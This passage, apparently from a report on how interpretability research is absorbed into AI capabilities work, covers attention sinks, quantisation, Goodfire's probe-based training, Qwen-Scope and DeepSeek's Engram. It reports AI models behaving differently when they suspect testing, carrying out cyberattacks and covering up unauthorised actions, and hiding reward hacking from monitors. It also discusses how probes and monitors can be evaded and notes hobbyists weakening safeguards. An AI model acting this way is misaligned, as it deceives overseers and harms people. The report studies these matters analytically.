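Efficiency researchers know the original model's perplexity and memory use, so they can tell within hours whether a change saves memory without making the predictions worse. When a version that uses less memory fails, they can also use the failure to find the cause, as Qualcomm did by exempting one kind of activation after another. An interpretability researcher who proposes an explanation of a circuit seldom has such a clear test. This way of working may help explain why papers on efficient methods cite interpretability more than most other papers do.

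The experiments can also be cheap. Xiao and colleagues tested StreamingLLM on open-weight models without retraining them and measured its speed on a single graphics processor. Dettmers and colleagues could test a 175-billion-parameter model because Meta had released its weights. Other organisations had already paid for the trained models, the most expensive complementary asset required for absorption.

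This advantage disappears when a remedy has to be part of the model from the start. StreamingLLM was immediately useful in existing models, but its advice to train future models with a sink had to wait for someone with a large training pipeline. OpenAI released models with a similar feature 23 months later. It also took 23 months for the Qualcomm team's gate to be tested at 15 billion parameters. Copying was faster once a large developer had shown that the learned sink worked in practice, and Xiaomi's report appeared five months after OpenAI's. Adding learned sinks to an existing model requires further training, so *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) still describes the workaround of keeping the first four tokens to prevent failure.

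Savings also begin as soon as the method works, because a company that serves a model pays for memory and energy on every request. Its engineers don't need to understand why attention sinks form before they keep four more tokens in memory, since they can measure the result and stop using the method if it fails.

### Who keeps the savings

Most of the benefit of a saving may go to people other than those who discovered it. Xiao and colleagues report that software from Nvidia, Intel and Hugging Face has adopted StreamingLLM. Dettmers and colleagues released their method as free software and built it into Hugging Face's widely used library. People who install such a library can benefit from the method without knowing about outlier dimensions.

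The benefit to users depends on their hardware. According to Dettmers and colleagues, a university server with eight 24-gigabyte consumer cards could run a model with 66 billion parameters in 16 bits and one with 175 billion in 8 bits. On a free cloud service, the limit rose from 1.3 billion parameters to 11 billion. A server with eight 80-gigabyte cards could already run the 175-billion-parameter model, but the 8-bit weights took 175 gigabytes instead of 350, which left room for more copies or more users. Dettmers and colleagues expected researchers with the least resources to benefit most, but they also warned that wealthy organisations could serve more models on the same machines and so increase their lead.

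Companies with many users probably save the most money, though they may not keep it all as profit. When competitors can install the same software, they can all lower their prices, which passes some of the savings to customers. A company keeps its advantage only if it has something the software does not provide, such as a model designed from the start to work with a small cache.

Chip companies also benefit because software that makes models run well on their processors helps sell those processors. Qualcomm had a reason to remove outliers entirely, since a model without them could run on simpler hardware. The method of Dettmers and colleagues needs some 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, and some low-power chips have no floating-point unit. Qualcomm published its code, so rival chip makers could use the idea too. Anyone who wanted the full saving still had to train a suitable model and buy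 a chip to run it on.

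## Frontier laboratories and the firms that build tools for them

Frontier laboratories come closest to meeting all five requirements for turning a finding into a capability gain. They have the weights of their own models, the computing power to test an idea at full scale, and the training runs and serving software that a finding would change. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have teams that research model internals.

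Frontier laboratories' motive for this research is partly commercial. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the research mainly on safety grounds, but also wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. That advantage would help sell a model, which is different from making the model more capable.

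### What outside work adds

A laboratory with all these resources may still learn little from a given paper if its staff already know most of it. OpenAI linked the learned sink in its gpt-oss models to outside work on model internals. This is one of the few documented cases of a frontier laboratory linking a design choice to such work, and even here the link doesn't show where the engineers got the idea.

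A clearer example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool Anthropic published in 2026 that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in one vector responds to a small change in each number of an earlier vector. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in the text. An extension called the R-lens, which computes the Jacobians differently, then appeared on the public forum LessWrong. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had built the same change into the J++ lens, a further version from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

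Their own contribution was to stop weighting all positions equally, since some of them produce very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. They sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, fitted a Jacobian J_c to each cluster, and combined them with learned weights w_c:

J = Σ w_c J_c

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. In the fellowship project's tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. The exchange took less than a year, and the project could start from the public improvement instead of rediscovering it. This is good evidence that a frontier laboratory absorbs public work quickly, but not that the work made its models stronger, because the improvement was to a tool for inspecting models.

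### Auditing a model and improving it

Laboratories are most open about the safety uses of this research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to more immediate problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, describes choosing problems whose solutions would help advanced AI turn out well and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

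That work addressed a problem in safety testing. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations that represented this suspicion and suppressed them by steering. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic could therefore judge how far to trust its results, which it could not have done by reading the model's answers.

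Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction in a similar way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but over the past year it moved to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers have a greater need for monitors that read a model's activations.

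Another reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted. The team also studies how training generalises. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

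Most of this work does not obviously make a model more capable. A monitor that reads activations adds to the cost of running the model without changing its test scores. Root-cause analysis is more general, since an engineer who can trace an attempted cover-up to something in training could perhaps use the same method to trace a weakness in mathematics. Better monitoring might also let a company release a powerful model sooner. The two teams report neither effect, but they are reporting on safety work, and an efficiency group in the same company would have little reason to publish what it had learned from them.

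Both teams now also judge their methods by whether they solve a practical problem. This should help findings get used sooner, possibly for capabilities as well as safety.

### Splitting a gradient into features

Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, wants to use knowledge of a model's internals to control its training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which Goodfire published in February 2026, calls this "intentional design". Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data or the objective and train again, with no way to correct what the model learns during training. Goodfire proposes looking at what a model would learn from each training example, then choosing which parts to keep.

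The essay illustrates this with a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder. For each feature k, it calculates

a_k = (1/T) Σ_t z_k,t (d_k · g_t)

where T is the number of tokens, z_k,t is the strength of the feature at token t, d_k is the feature's direction and g_t is the gradient in the residual stream. If g_t has its sign set to point the way training pushes the activations, a large positive a_k means that the text strengthens feature k.

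In an invented text of two tokens, "Arr" and "12", the pirate feature has strengths of 5 and 1, and the gradient pushes along its direction by 0.4 and 0. Its score is (5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 1.0. The arithmetic feature has strengths of 0 and 4, with pushes of 0.1 and 0.3, so it scores (0 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. Training on this text would teach pirate talk more strongly than arithmetic. In Goodfire's real example, the text also strengthened features unrelated to arithmetic, such as those for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So".

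The obvious next step is to delete the pirate part of the gradient. For a direction d of length 1, that means replacing g with

g − (g · d)d

This fails because the training text still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire's rule is therefore not to "fight" backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change. Goodfire lists preventative steering as one inspiration. In this method, the developer adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training, so the model can fit the pirate text without changing its weights to produce that direction itself. The developer stops adding the direction once training ends.

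Goodfire says the approach could make training both safer and more efficient. A person who picks the better of two answers gives the training process at most one bit of information. If the same person writes "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", the developer can match the sentence to the labels of particular features and change only those features. With more information from each piece of feedback, the developer would need less data, which would be a capability gain. For safety, Goodfire imagines using the same algorithm with a language model that reads a written constitution and decides what the trained model should learn from each example.

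Goodfire concedes that simpler methods could remove the pirate talk, such as generating arithmetic examples without it. As with steering and prompting, the new method will have to beat those alternatives. The method also depends on the quality of the features. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, pointed out that a sparse autoencoder may split one structure, such as the days of the week, into separate features. A developer who changed only the "Monday" feature would have to wait for "Tuesday" to come up in the training data.

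In September 2026, the non-profit institute Ai2 reported on a later project that was closer to ordinary practice. Goodfire had used Ai2's fully open materials to study preference training, which teaches a model from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains. It could do this because Ai2 had released the training data along with the model. Only the laboratory that built a closed frontier model could run the same analysis on it.

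### A probe as the source of reward

Goodfire's first demonstration aimed to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. It trained a probe to detect them and used the probe's output as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, whose weights stayed fixed. In simplified form, the reward for an answer y is

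r(y) = 1 − p(h₀(y))

where h₀(y) stands for the frozen copy's activations when it processes the answer and p is the probe's estimate that the answer contains a hallucination.

The frozen copy addresses a common objection, that training against a probe teaches a model to fool it. If the probe read the activations of the model in training, the model could earn more reward by representing the same false claim differently. The probe would stop working and the hallucinations would continue. With a frozen copy, the same answer to the same question always gets the same reward, so the model can earn more only by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write false claims that the probe fails to detect.

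Goodfire reports that the method removed hallucinations well and kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. To the company's surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the newly trained model's activations, although it had learned from the original model. This is good evidence against the claim that training a model on a probe always ruins the probe. The Cognitive Revolution adds that Goodfire also used the probe to steer the model's answers as it ran, so a fall in hallucinations in the full system would not be due to the training alone.

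Hallucination may also be an easy case. Ordinary tasks give a model little reward for inventing a fact when it could admit uncertainty or look the fact up. On a programming task, however, a model can raise its score by cheating, so penalising visible cheating gives it a strong incentive to hide the cheating. OpenAI found this effect, which it called obfuscated reward hacking, when it penalised models for thoughts about cheating in their written reasoning. Goodfire's result doesn't show that a frozen copy would prevent it. The company's founders agreed in the interview that their techniques were immature and that developers should probably not use them on frontier models yet.

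### Whether training on internals ruins them as a test

Even a method that works could deprive developers of a source of evidence. Amodei had proposed using interpretability as a test set, a check on the finished model that played no part in its training. If a developer trains a model until a probe detects no deception, that result is no longer much evidence that the model is honest. Critics of Goodfire argued that the slow cycle of training and testing the company wants to replace provides some of the best assurance that nobody has optimised a model's internals to look good.

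Goodfire suggests training a model with one set of tools and testing it with another. The training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, so sparse autoencoders would suit. A developer tests a model thoroughly only once before release, so those tests could use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model's internals. But the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, so a model that learned to evade one of them by departing from that assumption might evade the others too. Goodfire acknowledges this weakness and describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical.

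Every laboratory could use a published method of this kind, including one that skipped the separate test. The distinction between auditing and improvement matters most here, because adding a probe to the training objective improves the product but may weaken the protection that the probe gives users when a developer keeps it for testing.

### Who would buy such methods

Soon after the essay appeared, critics asked who Goodfire's customers would be if not frontier laboratories, since most of the money is in training frontier models. McGrath publicly replied that those laboratories would make terrible customers. There are very few of them and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. That would give the buyer a strong reason to build the technology itself, which it could easily do because the work is close to what it already does well. Goodfire would also struggle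 to sell a change to a customer's training process without first revealing how it worked. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, noting that a buyer cannot judge the value of information without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay.

McGrath did not rule out all sales to the laboratories. He mentioned monitoring tools and methods that help alignment while giving a small, bounded boost to capabilities, and gave reducing hallucinations as an example. He said he would endorse training on internals in a frontier model only with a strong solution to the problem of separate tests. One critic thought a frontier laboratory was more likely to buy the whole company.

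In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying the interpretability startup Goodfire. Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion early that year, and the price under consideration was at least four times that valuation. OpenAI's staff were trying at the time to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, according to reporting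 summarised in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

In November, the two companies agreed on a partnership instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four organisations whose researchers will work inside OpenAI. Goodfire will analyse model internals to monitor, debug and align training runs. The results will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who are to use them to improve safety, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

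The episode suggests that expertise can be scarce even at a frontier laboratory. OpenAI had model weights, computing power and a training pipeline, and it could read everything Goodfire had published, yet it still considered paying billions for the team. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that much useful knowledge is tacit and that people carry it. However, OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the team away from competitors, since Anthropic backs Goodfire. The partnership gives OpenAI unpublished knowledge, which it would still receive if other researchers published less. Debugging a training run could also save OpenAI a lot of money, but nothing it has announced shows that it will use Goodfire's methods to make its models stronger, or use a probe as a reward in training.

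### What silence can and cannot show

Laboratories can read everything that outsiders publish but disclose only part of what they do with it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has used a certain finding, and that the laboratory would reveal such a use 10% of the time. If it reveals nothing, the probability falls only to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

If the laboratory disclosed 80% of its uses, the same silence would reduce the probability of use to about 17%. When a company rarely discloses its uses, its silence is therefore only weak evidence of non-use, and it is not evidence of use.

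The laboratories probably disclose a biased sample of how they use model internals. A company gains trust by describing how it used internals to audit a model, but it would help competitors by describing how it used them to save 20% of its computing costs. The public record would therefore contain more safety uses than capability uses even if the two were equally common. Companies also have an incentive to withhold safety failures. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI laboratories alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

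They also limit what they release about model internals. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built to study attention heads. In one case study, the researchers examined a head that seemed to link places with people. They typed in their own sentences and noticed that the head attended from "Europe" to the only non-European country in a list. They then tested 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city.

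The public version of HeadVis leaves out two functions that helped in the study, one for typing in sentences and one that ranks all heads by how strongly they connect two chosen tokens. Luger and colleagues released the visual interface, a specification for the software behind it, and a demonstration on some heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 and all heads of Google's small Gemma 3 1B. They suggest having Claude write the missing software, so a capable reader may lose only a little time. Outsiders still cannot examine the other heads of Haiku 3.5. The omissions may have been for convenience and are not evidence of an attempt to hold back competitors.

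Outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps, but the companies help set the conditions. Altman had promised independent researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees have told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

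Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluator METR had found most informative in its November 2026 assessment of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers make faster progress. Some researchers have the same concern about publishing work on model internals.

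## Open-weight developers and independent builders

Several of the developers closest behind the frontier laboratories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, release their models' weights. They train their own large models, so they can use a published finding in the next one. Independent builders work alone or in small teams and mostly modify other people's models or train tiny ones. Both groups have used research on model internals.

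### How far behind open-weight models are

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Outside researchers could not get the weights of a comparable model until Meta released OPT-175B about two years later. Ben Cottier's study of how similar models spread, *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), concluded that a lack of computing power had held other developers back most, followed by a lack of engineering expertise.

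SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The gap later narrowed. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek matched it by December.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the number of days between each open-weight release and the release of the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on one common index. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind by this measure, so the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95.

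On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model had reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

These figures may understate how far open models are behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The comparisons also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. And the gap can change within weeks. In October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on another index, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By early December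 it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

People disagree about how the Chinese laboratories have kept up. American companies and government agencies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moonshot replied that K3's improvement came mainly from its own architecture, including Kimi Delta Attention. The commentator 佘 (2026) adds in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. That is some evidence that Chinese models don't depend entirely on distillation, but a laboratory could use both a better architecture and distilled data. Research on model internals doesn't play a large part in either explanation.

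### Qwen-Scope and unwanted language mixing

Alibaba's Qwen Team has published unusually detailed experiments on using models' internals to improve them. The team adopted sparse autoencoders, a tool developed largely at Western laboratories. The main early papers on applying them to language models appeared in September and October 2023, and OpenAI published its top-k version in June 2024. The Qwen Team released Qwen-Scope in April 2026, about 30 months after the first papers and 22 months after OpenAI's. Chinese researchers could use the tool sooner than this, since Boyi Deng, a core contributor to Qwen-Scope, had already used autoencoders to find language-specific features in 2025.

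According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained them on 0.5 billion tokens, far fewer than Google used for each of its Gemma Scope autoencoders.

The team first used them on models that slip into the wrong language. The value of the feature for Chinese rose over several tokens before the first stray Chinese word appeared. Subtracting the feature's direction just before that point made the switch less likely, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

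Doing this every time a model runs is inconvenient, so *Qwen-Scope* builds the correction into fine-tuning. To discourage stray Chinese, the team minimises

L = L_text + λ · average of Σ_s max(0, f_s(x) − α_j)

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the training text. The average covers activations x from texts in every language except Chinese, and the sum covers the Chinese features s. The encoder gives each feature a value f_s(x), and α_j is that feature's normal value in language j. If a feature's normal value in English is 0.2, a value of 0.9 on an English token gives a penalty of 0.7, and a value of 0.1 gives no penalty. The model can therefore keep the small amount of Chinese-related activation that is normal in English text.

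The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with 110,000 training examples. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of answers with stray text in each language. The last two columns give scores on general knowledge and programming tests after training against stray Chinese.

| Training | Chinese | Russian | Korean | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 52.15 | 95.87 |
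| With reinforcement learning | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 50.85 | 96.44 |
| With a rival penalty | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 50.74 | 94.71 |
| With the feature penalty | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 50.09 | 98.27 |

The feature penalty worked best for Chinese and Korean, but it was only slightly better than reinforcement learning for Chinese and slightly worse for Russian. It was more useful in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, where it reduced stray Chinese from 0.68% to 0.31% and reinforcement learning did not reduce it at all. Because the fault was rare, the method prevented it for about two users in a thousand in the larger model.

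The Qwen Team concludes that the penalty preserves general ability, but the results are mixed. The larger model lost 2.06 points on general knowledge and 2.88 on a test of common sense, but gained 2.40 on programming. The rival methods also lost more than a point on general knowledge, so the feature penalty may have caused only part of that loss.

### Producing rare failures on purpose

The team also tried to stop models from repeating the same text endlessly. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this because the fault is so rare. The team's method has the model write a group of answers to each question, and training favours the answers that score better than the rest of the group. If one answer in 1,000 gets stuck in a loop, a group of eight has only about a 0.8% chance of containing one, so training almost never has a looping answer to penalise.

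To find the features responsible, the researchers compared each repeated token's activations at its first and last appearance. Some features grew much stronger as the loop went on. Suppressing them reduced repetition, and strengthening them caused it in otherwise normal answers. These features were also active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as copying out the options of a multiple-choice question. The team therefore decided not to penalise them directly, although it had done so with the language features.

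Instead, it steered one answer in every group towards repetition and left the others alone, so that training always had a bad example to learn from. Endless repetition soon became very rare in all three models tested (1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters), while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly.

The effect on other abilities varied. The largest model's score on school mathematics in several languages rose from 76.56% to 82.40%, compared with 77.64% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model stuck in a loop cannot finish a calculation, which may explain part of this gain. The middle-sized model's score on following precise instructions fell from 71.04% to 68.96%, a bigger loss than ordinary training caused.

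The researchers had first tried to steer the model towards better answers. This failed because steering could not produce correct reasoning over many steps, and it risked making the text less fluent. Less fluent text does no harm in an answer the model is being trained to avoid. At least in these experiments, features were more useful for removing a known fault than for adding an ability.

Features can also help choose training data. The team looked for safety-related features that its existing examples rarely activated and generated 4,000 new examples to activate them. Combined with 4,000 ordinary safety examples, these gave Qwen3-8B a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% from 8,000 ordinary examples and 78.75% from 120,000. Alibaba Cloud describes this as a roughly 15-fold gain in data efficiency. But the improvement over 8,000 ordinary examples came entirely from the model refusing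 fewer harmless requests, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

These results show what the tools can do in controlled experiments. The reinforcement-learning tests started from models that the team had fine-tuned for the purpose, and neither the technical report nor Alibaba Cloud's announcement names a released Qwen model that was trained with these methods. It is not known whether Alibaba has used them in production, though it has the pipeline to do so and a reason to, since its customers, like other developers', complain about models that slip into the wrong language or get stuck repeating themselves.

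### Did research on internals shape DeepSeek's Engram?

DeepSeek used research on internals to argue for a new component and then to explain why it worked. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram, which gives a transformer a large table of stored vectors that it looks up using the last few tokens. When the model processes "Curie" after "Marie", for example, it can fetch a vector for the pair instead of working out the name's meaning over several layers.

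The fetched vector e may be irrelevant, because the same words can mean different things and unrelated phrases can share a row in the table. The model therefore computes a gate between 0 and 1:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

and adds αW_V e to the residual stream, apart from a small further adjustment. Here h is the model's current vector, d is its length, norm rescales a vector, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. If the stored information does not suit the context, α should be close to zero.

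To justify the design, Cheng and colleagues cited two studies of model internals, which found that a model uses several early layers to recognise a common name made of several tokens. Cheng and colleagues argued that this wastes layers that could do harder work. After training, they examined their own models with the logit lens, which applies the final prediction step to the vectors in earlier layers, and with a measure of similarity between layers. They concluded that Engram had relieved the early layers of this recognition work and so made the network effectively deeper.

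A model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on general knowledge and 5.0 points higher on a set of hard reasoning tasks than a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation. If Engram only stored facts, the larger gain would probably be on knowledge, so the result fits the explanation based on the model's internals but doesn't prove it.

The design has other origins too. Language models based on short word sequences are much older than transformers, and Cheng and colleagues took their method of looking up rows from work published in 2017. They chose the table's size through training runs, which gave the best results when the table had 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive at any one token and the model's specialised sub-networks had the rest. A team that had never read the internals studies could have found the same answer, though it might have had less reason to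 try.

When DeepSeek put Engram into a released model, it made its design choices mainly for engineering reasons. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two Engram modules with 196 billion parameters in total. DeepSeek dropped one part of the original design because its benefit did not justify the added complexity, and placed the modules to balance memory use during training. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar memory layer, but this does not show that Alibaba took the idea from DeepSeek.

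Outside researchers soon studied the released models' internals to make them cheaper. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that emptying the tables in V4.1-Flash lowered its score on questions about obscure people and works by 36.8 points, a loss of more than two thirds. This shows that the trained model relies on the tables, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had been trained without them.

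The tables fill 203 gigabytes, so storing them in fewer bits would save a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues found that the usual rule, keeping the most frequently used rows precise, worked worse than choosing rows at random, because the gate nearly shuts out common phrases. In a question about who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the parts of "Pianoplayers". The team read a one-bit version of every row, computed the gate from it, and fetched more precise data only where the gate made the extra precision matter. This reduced the tables' use of graphics memory by a factor of 7.8 and raised the model's output by 11 to 31%. Scores on the same questions fell by about one point in the less precise setting and 0.2 points in the more precise one.

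### Contests to train a small GPT

Independent builders cannot train a model like V4.1-Flash, but they can compete in public contests that use much smaller models. In the best-known contest, modded-nanoGPT, people race to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of performance on eight graphics processors. Everyone starts from the current record-holder's code. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that time, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

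At least four changes drew on knowledge of model internals.

| Change | Observation behind it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Smear module, 2025 | Some heads only look at the previous token | About 1.5 s |
| Attention gate, 2025 | Heads need a way to do nothing | About 0.5 s |
| Partial key offset, December 2025 | Induction heads need two layers | Most of 2.4 s |
| Gated exclusive self-attention, May 2026 | Attention repeats information already in the residual stream | 0.6 s |

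The key offset has the clearest connection to interpretability. ClassicLarry (2025), in *New WR 128.8s*, replaced half the numbers in each token's key with those from the previous token's key. In "Marie Curie", half of the key at "Curie" then comes from "Marie", so a later "Marie" can match it without a previous-token head. ClassicLarry describes the change in the code as enabling induction in one layer, and the discussion links to an illustrated explanation of induction heads.

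ClassicLarry wondered whether the idea was new, then found a similar one in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2025). In that paper, researchers at the Chinese company Baichuan analysed induction heads and changed attention to make them easier to form. They remarked that few others had used such analysis to modify transformers. Another participant pointed to code from 2020, written before the main papers on induction heads, that also shifted half the dimensions. The finding about induction heads gave ClassicLarry a good reason to try the change, but somebody could have thought of it without knowing the finding.

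The same contributor introduced the smear module and the attention gate, and described them in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The smear module adds a little of the previous token's vector to the current one, about 7% on average, so that no attention head has to do this. The gate works much like the one Alibaba's researchers had tested at 15 billion parameters, and it weakened the attention sink at the start of the text.

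Three Yale students set the May 2026 record and explained it in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). Earlier researchers had noticed that the output of attention partly repeats the current token's own value vector, which the model already has. The students let each attention head learn how much of the repeated part to remove, which improved the model enough to shorten training by 30 steps. Always removing the repeated part did not get the model to the required level. Adding an explicit attention sink didn't help either, because the model already used the marker at the start of each document as one.

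Knowledge of internals looks like a minor source of progress in this contest. Even if the key offset accounts for the whole 2.4 seconds, these four changes together reduced training time by only about 4%, while the record time fell roughly 33-fold over the life of the contest. However, other records may have used such ideas without mentioning them, and METR warns that a list of records leaves out failed attempts.

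Some contestants also do internals research. ClassicLarry investigated how a model could predict an odd web address perfectly the second time it appeared, which led to a change in how far back the attention layers reach. In *Finding the Uncertainty Vector in GPT2 Scale Transformers*, the same contributor found that one number in the residual stream indicates how uncertain the model is. Like the efficiency researchers, these builders can test an idea against a clear target almost immediately.

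Ideas also move between small builders and large laboratories. By March 2026 a contestant had adapted part of DeepSeek's Engram, published only that January. In the other direction, the Muon optimiser used to train Kimi K2 began in the contest, though it came from work on optimisation and has no obvious link to research on model internals.

### What each group lacks

The large open-weight developers have most of what they need to use a finding. Qwen-Scope shows that Alibaba has the expertise, and DeepSeek went from a paper on Engram to a released model in eight months. Compared with the American frontier laboratories, they mainly lack money and computing power. 佘 points out that from late July until K3.1 Pro appeared, Chinese companies released only fast, cheap models and no flagships. Findings that save computation should be especially attractive to them, but the catch-up equation implies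 that a developer three or four months behind has less to copy than one that is years behind.

A company that gives its weights away also sees less feedback from users, because many people run the model on other companies' machines. This disadvantage may be harder to remove by reading papers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users.

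Independent builders have motive and sometimes expertise, but they can rarely test whether an idea works at scale. ClassicLarry had studied language models for only six months, in spare time from a job unrelated to AI, and had no colleagues in the field. The contest partly made up for this by providing tested code and quick feedback. When some readers objected to publishing capability research on a forum concerned with AI safety, ClassicLarry replied that the laboratories were probably far ahead of anything in the post. That may be true of many such tricks, though a contest can produce something the laboratories want, as happened with Muon.

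Small builders also work with much smaller versions of the same tools. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* covers one layer and used about 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Alibaba used. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, with each autoencoder trained on 110 million tokens of code. It describes the autoencoders as a way to choose features for training a draft model. A draft model is a small model that proposes tokens for the large one to check, which can make generation faster. People who lack the resources to train autoencoders can browse the features from *Qwen-Scope* on the website Neuronpedia.

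Hobbyists have also used published findings about model internals to weaken the safeguards of open-weight models. The Qwen Team forbids using its tools to produce harmful material, but acknowledges that interpretability research does not yet offer enough protection against misuse. A developer that has released its weights has few ways to enforce such a rule.

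## AI agents as readers of research

Independent builders often have a good reason to use a finding but nobody who knows the literature well. AI agents might provide that expertise. An agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, with tools such as web search and a code editor. Current agents can find papers, write code and run experiments. If they do this well, expertise could become one of the easier to meet of the five requirements for using a finding, although an organisation once needed years to build it.

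### Reproducing a known improvement

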